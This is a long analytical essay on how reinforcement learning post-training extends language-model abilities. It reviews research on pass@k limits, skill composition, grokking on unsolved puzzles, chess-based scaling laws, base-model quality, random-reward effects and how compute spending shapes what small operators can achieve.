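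Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. It picks A 50 per cent of the time and then succeeds in 60 per cent of cases. It picks B 49 per cent of the time and succeeds in 10 per cent. It picks C only 1 per cent of the time but then always succeeds. The average success rate is 35.9 per cent, so training raises A's score in proportion to 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.359) = 0.12 and C's in proportion to 0.01 × (1 − 0.359) = 0.006. A's score rises almost twenty times as fast as C's, and the model's solutions concentrate on A even though C succeeds more often. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage.

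Once B has disappeared and the model picks A 99 per cent of the time, the average is 60.4 per cent. A is now slightly below average, so its score falls and C's rises. In this exploration stage, longer training widens the model's range. This requires C to still turn up in some rollouts, which may not happen in a real run with few samples.

The theory explains how both results are possible, but the available training histories do not clearly follow the order of stages it predicts. When Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 steps, its range on AIME 2025 and Minerva grew slightly, then shrank below its starting point. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach the second stage, but NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains faded after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes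 declined. Training for longer therefore takes a lot of compute and may not extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base.

### Combining skills the model already has

A second reply is that new abilities can come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with artificial functions that change strings of letters, so that the answers could not have been in the pretraining data. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, f turns "abc" into "cba" and g turns that into "cbaa".

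Researchers first taught a model individual functions by ordinary next-token training, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that applied two functions in a row. The model learned to handle pairs that were not in its training data and chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model had already learned that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

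The result depended on the choice of training problems. In their post on the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but left it unable to combine them. They also object to the pass@k evidence, arguing that base models overtake trained models only on tasks where the base model already does well given enough attempts. Such tasks leave little room for new solutions to appear.

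Most other experiments also find that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, but they differ on what this requires. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pretrained a small model on chains of simple symbol-replacement rules, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their model learned to handle more numbers than it had trained on and arrangements it had not seen, though it stayed weak on some lopsided ones.

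*OMEGA* (2025) reports less encouraging results. After training, its models often scored above 69 per cent on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. They had trained only on the separate skills, as had the string model when it failed. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends that developers train on tasks with several steps, because practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not improve performance on combined tasks.

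Combined tasks alone were not enough in *Select and Improve* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five arithmetic problems. The training worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains, but without them it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Based on the missing-signal calculation, this is probably because a model that never links two steps will almost never complete a chain of three, whereas one that has seen a few short chains will sometimes succeed and can learn from those successes.

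### Sudden success after long failure

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose problems that their base model could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for its solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept any tape containing a given pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed all 100 test puzzles before training, with 128 attempts at each, and solved all of them afterwards.

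Ordinary GRPO made no progress because no program ever passed all its tests. The team therefore began with partial credit, so that a program passing six tests out of ten earned 0.6. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally wrote a program that passed every test. The team then rewarded only such programs. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent, a pattern known as grokking.

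The group calculation helps explain the long wait. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, about one in 13 groups of 16 contains a success. That is enough for slow progress, but an operator who judged the run by its first few hundred steps would have stopped it. The 450 steps took about 350,000 rollouts, which is practical with a 4-billion-parameter model and short puzzles but would take far more compute with a large model doing hour-long tasks.

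The 12,800 failed attempts are compatible with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,000, so a defender of the ceiling could still argue that the base model had some chance of success. No number of failures could rule that out, because, as Wu and colleagues explain, a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. But for a developer, a model that goes from succeeding once in 4,000 attempts to succeeding nearly always has, in practice, gained a new ability.

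Sun and colleagues also found limits to the method. On a harder family of the same puzzles, partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles resembled the target. Training on another kind of pattern-matching puzzle led to success, but training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the tape as a number did not.

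Sun and colleagues then trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Unlike *OMEGA*'s models, it learned to combine skills it had practised separately. In three cases shown, it solved 60 to 70 per cent of the combined problems, up from almost none. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because their parts can be joined. The model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new kind of solution.

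### A curriculum with a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues designed a method for problems that give reinforcement learning little or no signal because the model rarely or never solves them. In each of three rounds, they gave the current model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. They selected 20 to 43 problems, some that the model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and others that it seemed likely to solve with slightly more than 256. They then obtained a structured solution to each from a stronger model and fine-tuned the current model on these solutions. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on problems hard enough to teach it something but not so hard that every group of attempts failed.

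They tried this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 as tests. On average, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by half a percentage point, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the curriculum raised pass@256 from 46.7 to 60.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a gain of four problems, and from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025, a gain of three.

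Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B got 0 per cent on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 23 per cent with 256, although Alibaba reports 76 per cent for a single attempt when the model reasons at length. A tight limit on answer length would explain this, and part of the apparent gain may then come from learning to finish within the limit. The count of problems that became solvable, 226 out of 538, is also rough, because the number of unsolved problems for one model is given as 86, but its benchmark scores imply 53.

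The results do not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the curriculum, because no model in the comparison had just one of the two. If the teacher's solutions were essential, the experiment is also consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. The small number of examples is new. Two or three dozen solutions per round, for problems that the model seldom or never solved, take far less work than the 800,000 that DeepSeek used for its distillations.

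### What a small operator can expect

The most recent large comparison suggests that both sides are describing real effects, but on different tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, using about 1.6 million rollouts each. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, where the starting models were already strong. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen base rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The rise in both Composer 2's average and best-of-k scores fits the BoxNet pattern, because its base model had never trained with Cursor's tools.

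The team also compared the methods that the Qwen model used before and after training, on 240 questions with 16 answers per question from each version. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model lacked a method, since one that it used 5 per cent of the time would be absent from 44 per cent of such samples. The base model may well have been able to use binary search but rarely did so.

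Training a model to choose the right method the first time is valuable even if it doesn't let the model solve any new problems. A lawyer who asks a question gets one answer and has no automatic check to pick the best of 256. There is also much left to gain on problems the base model can already solve in some of its attempts. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, every trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 on new olympiad-style problems, and more than 20 points below it on the easier MATH-500. For an operator with a few hundred chips, closing part of that gap is the most dependable use of reinforcement learning.

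An operator can test beforehand which tasks are suitable for reinforcement learning by sampling the base model on them. At R1-Zero's cost per rollout, 256 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $10,000. The actual cost would be lower, because that figure includes training updates, which sampling doesn't require. Tasks the base model solves at least occasionally can go straight into training, while those it almost never solves need partial credit, easier related tasks, a teacher model's solutions, or a better base model.

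Partial credit is easy to give for a program with many tests, but hard to define for a legal argument or a scientific hypothesis. A teacher model helps only if it can solve the task. A developer who starts from the strongest open-weight model has no stronger open model to use as a teacher, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models for this purpose. On the hardest tasks, that developer may have to wait until someone releases a better base model.

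## How the quality of the base sets the returns to reinforcement learning

Waiting for a better base model is worthwhile only if the same reinforcement learning achieves more on it. Cursor's experiment with three versions of one coding model suggested that it does. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this far more thoroughly in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretraining chess models from scratch and running reinforcement learning 36 times from bases of different quality.

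### A chess version of language-model training

Chess lets researchers control everything a model sees in pretraining and check every move exactly. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games played on the website Lichess in 2022. They wrote each move as four tokens, one each for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check or castling. Pretraining runs used between 200 million and 52 billion tokens.

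Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason before moving. Each example listed several ways the game might continue, written entirely in chess moves, and ended with the best one. For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO on puzzles with only one correct solution. The model made eight attempts at each puzzle, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. To rule out memorised answers, the team deleted every pretraining game that reached a position from the puzzles.

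The 36 runs started from checkpoints saved at different points in the pretraining of models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Even at this size, 2,000 steps with a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 H200-hours. The same sweep with large language models would cost more than any university could pay.

### Loss predicts the level and tokens predict the slope

Within the range tested, the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt rose by roughly the same amount each time the computation for reinforcement learning grew tenfold:

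R(C) = R_ref + B × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R_ref is the score at a reference amount C_ref, and B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. Shen and colleagues set C_ref at 10²⁰ operations.

The best predictor of R_ref was the pretraining loss, which here means the average error in predicting human games that the model had not seen. The lower the loss, the higher the score after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was −0.93 when the team compared models at 10¹⁶ operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰, so long reinforcement learning made the influence of the base more regular. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the fitted curve is

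R_ref = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

where L is the loss. This curve explained 98 per cent of the variation in scores at the reference point. A similar curve explained only 70 per cent of the variation in scores before reinforcement learning, which suggests that an early test score can misjudge a base.

The slope B depended mainly on how many tokens the base was trained on. Its correlation with the logarithm of the token count was 0.84, and larger models improved slightly faster for the same number of tokens. The slope was much harder to predict than the level, partly because it shrinks when a model approaches the top score on an easy test.

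For example, consider two models of the same size, a strong one with a loss of 0.50 and a weak one with a loss of 0.55. The strong model has trained on ten times as many tokens. The formula gives it a reference score of 24.2 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for the weak model. The fits imply that ten times as many tokens add about 1.7 points to the slope, so if the weak model gains 3 points for each tenfold increase in computation (an illustrative value), the strong model gains about 4.7.

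| Computation for reinforcement learning (operations) | Weak base (per cent solved) | Strong base (per cent solved) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| 10¹⁹ | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 14.2 | 24.2 |

The weak model would need more than 150 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match what the strong model achieves with 10¹⁸ operations. Training both with equal compute widens the gap between them from 6.6 points to 10. An operator with a limited number of chips would therefore gain more from downloading a better base model than from any cluster expansion it could plausibly afford.

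The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because performance eventually levels off during reinforcement learning. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to show this. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 per cent and were also higher for bases with lower loss.

To check the law, the team removed one run at a time and predicted its scores from the other 35. These predictions used the measured loss of the removed run's base model and were typically off by one percentage point. In a harder test, the team removed all runs of one size at a time. The typical error was below two points for the three smaller sizes but almost five for the largest, the only size that had to be predicted from smaller models alone.

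### How a developer should divide its computing

The study also compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent at small budgets to 32 per cent at large ones. Extrapolating with the fitted law, Shen and colleagues found that the best share rose from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Pretraining is the better use of the budget while the base is weak, but its gains shrink as the base improves, and reinforcement learning then deserves a larger share.

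These shares apply to a developer that pays for both stages. An operator that downloads its base has no pretraining budget to reallocate, so it should keep spending on reinforcement learning as long as the improvement justifies the price. This is why an 85 per cent share of added training could make sense for Composer 2.5.

The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on what the developer wants to maximise. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but the larger models' pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16. These results agree with Yue and colleagues' pass@k results.

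### What changed in the choice of moves

Shen and colleagues also used chess to examine the disputed claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's existing preferences. They estimated the probability that a model gave to every legal move, averaging over 128 reasoning traces for each position, and tracked how those probabilities changed during training.

If training only sharpened the model, the new probability of each move would be proportional to the old one raised to some fixed power above 1. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best single power accounted for 17 per cent of the change after 750 steps, so training had changed the move probabilities differently in different positions.

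On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three choices. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5 per cent. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95 per cent probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the right move the most likely.

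But training also strengthened the model's preference for wrong answers it already favoured, and did so more often on hard puzzles, which helps to explain why pass@16 barely moved. In their written reasoning, models learned to consider more and better alternatives, but they did not look further ahead and rarely found solutions that required a long sequence of moves. More reinforcement learning of the same kind may therefore help little with tasks that need long plans.

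### How far the chess results carry over

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with language on a smaller scale. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They gave each version the same fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Lower loss again predicted higher scores, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. All 14 versions came from one pretraining run, in which loss fell as the token count rose, so the experiment cannot separate loss from token count as predictors.

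The chess, mathematics and coding experiments all found that a better base raises the return to reinforcement learning, and the same is likely true of large models. The size of the effect measured in chess is less likely to carry over. DeepSeek-V3 has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest chess model that went through reinforcement learning, and its pretraining used about 50,000 times as much computation as the largest pretraining run in the chess study. Chess also needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the world.

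In the chess fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens cut the part of the loss due to limited data almost fivefold, while a standard estimate for language implies a cut of about half. The best split of a budget in chess is thus a poor guide to the best split for a language model. An operator also can't rank models from different companies by their loss, because each comparison in the study held the kind of pretraining text fixed.

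### Coverage and the cost of exploration

A base model's coverage is the probability it gives to good answers. Coverage determines how much sampling exploration takes, because a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average for each success.

On long tasks, small differences in skill become enormous differences in cost. Consider a task with ten steps, all of which must be right.

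| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 11% | 9.3 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 30% | 0.0006% | 169,000 |

At R1-Zero's four cents per attempt, one success would cost 37 cents for the 80 per cent model, $41 for the 50 per cent model and about $6,800 for the 30 per cent model. A better base therefore saves computation on every hard problem in the training set.

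*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies this computational role of the base. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), that paper argues that a base must reach a minimum capability before reinforcement learning brings gains. Partial credit and easier practice problems reduce the computation the search needs, as the experiments on initially unsolvable puzzles showed, but they work only if the base already has some related skill.

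Coverage also links pretraining loss to the results of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues cite a proof in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage. A model that predicts good mathematical writing well will sometimes produce it. But average loss over all text is a poor measure of coverage on one kind of task, so two models of the same size and similar general quality can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning.

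### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on the number game Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen scored about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and it checked and backtracked more as it later improved. Size alone did not produce the habits, since even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked.

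To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Two controls ruled out the extra text as the explanation. Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent when the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length. Examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers helped Llama as much as correct ones did.

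The team then tried a less specialised remedy. It used a larger Qwen model to find web pages about mathematics that showed the habits and rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, this version also matched Qwen. A control version, trained on pages without the habits but rewritten in the same way, improved little. By the rule of thumb for training computation, one H100 could train on the 8.3 million tokens in about six minutes, excluding the work of preparing them.

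This is strong evidence that a small amount of training can give a model a habit it lacks, but weaker evidence about subjects such as law or medicine, because the researchers chose Countdown partly for how little knowledge it requires.

### Repairing Llama for mathematics

Llama needed a much larger repair for competition mathematics. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same two 3-billion-parameter bases on mathematics problems. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and more accurate, while Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

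Wang and colleagues tried many kinds of continued pretraining on Llama, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. The results depended heavily on the quality of the text. Twenty billion tokens from one collection of mathematical web pages brought large gains, while the same amount from another brought almost none and did not stop the repetition. Adding long worked solutions helped further but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy. They steadied it by raising the limit on answer length in stages.

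The amount of text mattered too. Versions of Llama trained on 70 billion and 100 billion extra tokens scored about the same on ordinary benchmarks before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards. An operator that compared only those earlier scores would have seen no reason to train on the last 30 billion tokens.

For the full run, the team trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion that included more worked solutions. This raised its MATH-500 score from 7.4 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent before any reinforcement learning, depending on the mix of data in the second stage. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on the longest solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B across the mathematics tests. Its success again depended on stronger models, including R1, which had written some of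 the solutions it was trained on.

### Reinforcement learning before pretraining is finished

A base can also be weak because its pretraining stopped early. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and ran reinforcement learning on versions saved along the way. For the version saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from about 2 to 18 per cent.

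That figure overstates the early model's typical result. The team repeated the early runs with four random seeds and reported the best, according to its earlier account of the project, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026). Some of the other runs did not improve the model at all, although their training rewards looked almost the same. The problem disappeared after about 10 billion tokens.

On MATH, whose problems are harder, reinforcement learning raised scores by 5 to 10 points but never matched fine-tuning on worked solutions. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a model with four times as many parameters, which scored higher from the start but gained no more from reinforcement learning. They also added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining. This made the gains from reinforcement learning much larger, enough to match fine-tuning. The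 extra text increased pretraining computation by 20 per cent, compared with 300 per cent for the larger model.

Runs with 5 and 64 attempts per problem ended at about the same accuracy, but versions of the base model with a higher pass@k before training generally ended with higher accuracy.

These experiments also suggest that whether reinforcement learning can extend a base model's limits depends on whether the model was fine-tuned first. Reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning barely changed them. An operator may therefore gain more by training a raw pretrained model than a finished assistant, if the developer publishes both. The evidence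 comes from small models and at most 32 attempts per question, far fewer than the hundreds at which Yue and colleagues saw some base models outperform their reinforcement-trained versions.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied reinforcement learning to a larger model, the open 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, at different stages of pretraining and tested it on freshly generated arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, mostly ordinary web text, reinforcement learning raised the score by less than half a percentage point. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5 per cent of the problems before reinforcement learning, but the same training added almost 80 points on average. Two other versions of the model both started at 3.5 per cent, but their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 per cent.

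A 7-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing at a stage when Bansal and colleagues' much smaller one, trained on far fewer but more heavily mathematical tokens, was already improving. The tests and the length of training differed, but the contrast supports their view that relevant pretraining text matters more than size. Accuracy before reinforcement learning can therefore fail to show whether a base will learn, so a short trial of reinforcement learning is a safer way to choose one.

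### Random rewards and contaminated tests

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that some models improved even when their answers were rewarded at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

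A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a probability, favours behaviour that is already common. In Qwen's case, that behaviour was reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the model's strength instead, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

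A third explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60 per cent of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) then trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random rewards pushes the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of working them out.

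Memorisation probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, especially as the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025, but it cannot explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, but not on the other tasks it tried. Mao and colleagues saw large gains on their new arithmetic problems once OLMo-2 had begun continued pretraining on more selective text. Random rewards raised the score of the first version they tested from that stage by an average of 27 points, but nearly all of the gain came from four of the eight runs. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average effect ranged from a 12-point loss to that 27-point gain, so developers could not rely on it.

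In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other from just after the start of continued pretraining. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. Because the training signal was identical, the difference must come from the models themselves.

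These findings weaken part of the evidence on reinforcement learning, because so many experiments used Qwen2.5 models and older mathematics tests. A gain on MATH-500 may have little to do with the reward the developer designed. Memorised answers could also inflate a base model's pass@k and make its range look wider than it is. That would favour Yue and colleagues' conclusion in mathematics, though they also found the pattern in programming. Developers can guard against both errors by testing on problems written after the base model's release and comparing their results with those from random rewards.

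### Which weaknesses a small cluster can repair

A missing reasoning habit is the weakness that takes the least compute to fix. Training on a few million well-chosen tokens gave Llama the habit of checking its work and backtracking, and any operator with a single machine could run that training.

Fixing a base model's weakness in one field takes further training on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which a modest cluster can manage. At 40 per cent of peak speed, training Llama on the 220 billion tokens used to fix its weakness would take about 2,750 H100-hours, or $5,500 at $2 an hour. Training a base with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2.5, on the same number of tokens would take about 29,000 H100-hours, or just over a day on a thousand chips. Real runs are slower than such estimates imply. Thomson's continued pretraining took nearly six times as long, so a week is more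 realistic.

Finding good text in the field is probably a bigger obstacle to such a repair than computing power. *OctoThinker* shows that training on the wrong collection achieves little. Mathematics has large public collections and plenty of worked solutions from stronger models, but a national legal system or a small language may have neither. Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to their 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, so it is uncertain how many tokens it would take to repair a large base.

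Weak general knowledge and poor coverage of many fields are much harder to fix, because no single collection of text supplies what is missing. Post-training barely improved Nemotron-Cascade 2's broad knowledge, and reinforcement learning added little to K2 Think V2's science scores. A developer would have to repeat something close to the original pretraining. For a base with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that would take about two million H100-hours, or twelve weeks on a thousand H100s if everything works the first time. An operator that can spare those weeks no longer needs to download a base. Others must rely on whichever company publishes the best base for their models' general ability.

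## Whether a small cluster can keep pace as the frontier spends more

A small operator gets its base models from other companies but competes with them in post-training, which it pays for itself. In January 2025, a week after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that small spenders would soon fall behind in post-training. He argued that producing R1 from DeepSeek-V3 was probably very cheap because every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Several companies could therefore make good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" that would pass as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

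In Amodei's view, greater efficiency would not keep the low-compute route open. He guessed that better algorithms were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year, but expected companies to spend all the savings on more capable models.

### How fast spending on reinforcement learning grew

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in 2025 how long reinforcement learning would remain a small part of training compute. OpenAI's o3 had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, which came out four months earlier. If that compute kept rising tenfold every few months, reinforcement learning would use as much as the largest total training runs within about a year. Its growth would then slow to that of training as a whole, about fourfold a year.

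The forecast relied on an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning had used about 20 per cent as much compute as V3's pretraining and had generated about two trillion tokens. DeepSeek's later disclosures show that the estimate was too high. The two reinforcement learning runs together used about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The R1-Zero run would have produced only 0.2 trillion tokens even if every rollout had reached the length limit. If reinforcement learning compute rises tenfold every four months, the lower starting point would push back the forecast date by two or three months.

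The leading laboratories rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so the best figure from 2026 comes from Cursor. By the estimates given earlier, Composer 2.5's added training took between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. R1's added training took at most about 1.7 × 10²³, if DeepSeek's chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining. Compute therefore grew roughly 100 to 200 times in sixteen months, or tenfold every seven or eight months. This growth is slower than the jump from o1 to o3 but much faster than fourfold a year. The comparison is rough because Cursor's total includes continued pretraining.

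Spending soared, as Amodei predicted, but this did not shut out small projects altogether. Thomson Reuters's final run used only somewhat more computation than R1's added training, and in August 2026 its model matched Claude Opus 4.8 in law. This was possible partly because Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning. When companies publish finished reasoning models, those who build on them benefit from some of the spending on reinforcement learning as well as on pretraining.

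### A scaling law with a ceiling

Whether a hundredfold lead in computation is decisive depends on how much each further increase achieves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips measuring this. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and, every 100 steps, had the model answer each one 16 times. The average share of correct answers closely followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of computation:

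R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

Here C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The straight line from the chess study can fit the middle of such a curve well, but it misses the flattening at the top. The choice of curve matters for prediction. Khatri and colleagues fitted two curves to the first half of the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The log-sigmoid curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, and the score levelled off near 65.

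Two of the published fits, one for 768 rollouts per update and the other for 2,048, show how much tenfold more computation raises the score early and late in training. The table uses an illustrative starting score of 25 per cent for both runs.

| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts per update (per cent correct) | 2,048 rollouts per update (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 38.9 | 27.1 |
| 20,000 | 60.3 | 54.1 |
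| 200,000 | 61.0 | 64.2 |
| Ceiling, A | 61.0 | 64.5 |

For the smaller batch, the first tenfold increase adds 21 points. At 20,000 GPU-hours, (C_mid / C)^B is (2,542 / 20,000)^1.92, or 0.019, so the model has already made 98 per cent of its possible gain. The second tenfold increase adds less than one point. (The row for 200,000 hours extrapolates to twice the length of the longest run.)

An operator with 500 of these chips could reach 20,000 GPU-hours in under two days. A rival with ten times as many chips would gain almost nothing on this model and these problems by training for the same two days with the same settings. To benefit from its extra chips, a large laboratory therefore has to raise the ceiling on performance.

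Some ways of raising the ceiling take no extra chips. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 52 to 61 per cent. Replacing the clipped loss, a close relative of the one in GRPO, with either of two newer losses also helped a great deal. The team published the full recipe, so a small operator can use it without repeating the research. The changes seem partly to substitute for one another, since removing them one at a time from the finished recipe left the ceiling within the two-point margin of error and mainly reduced speed.

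The other ways of raising the ceiling favour whoever has more chips. Increasing the limit on answer length from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 raised the ceiling from 61.0 to 64.5 per cent but more than quadrupled C_mid. Using a larger model raised the ceiling most. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had a fitted ceiling of 71 per cent, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

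The table also shows that short trials can mislead operators. The smaller batch is ahead until about 40,000 GPU-hours and behind afterwards, so a team that picked the winner at 20,000 hours would choose the one with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues propose fitting the curve to the early part of each run and comparing the predicted ceilings. That worked well in mathematics and in one run that added programming. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such predictions depends on the training problems and the kind of test, so an operator working in law or medicine should trust them less.

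### Does reinforcement learning scale poorly?

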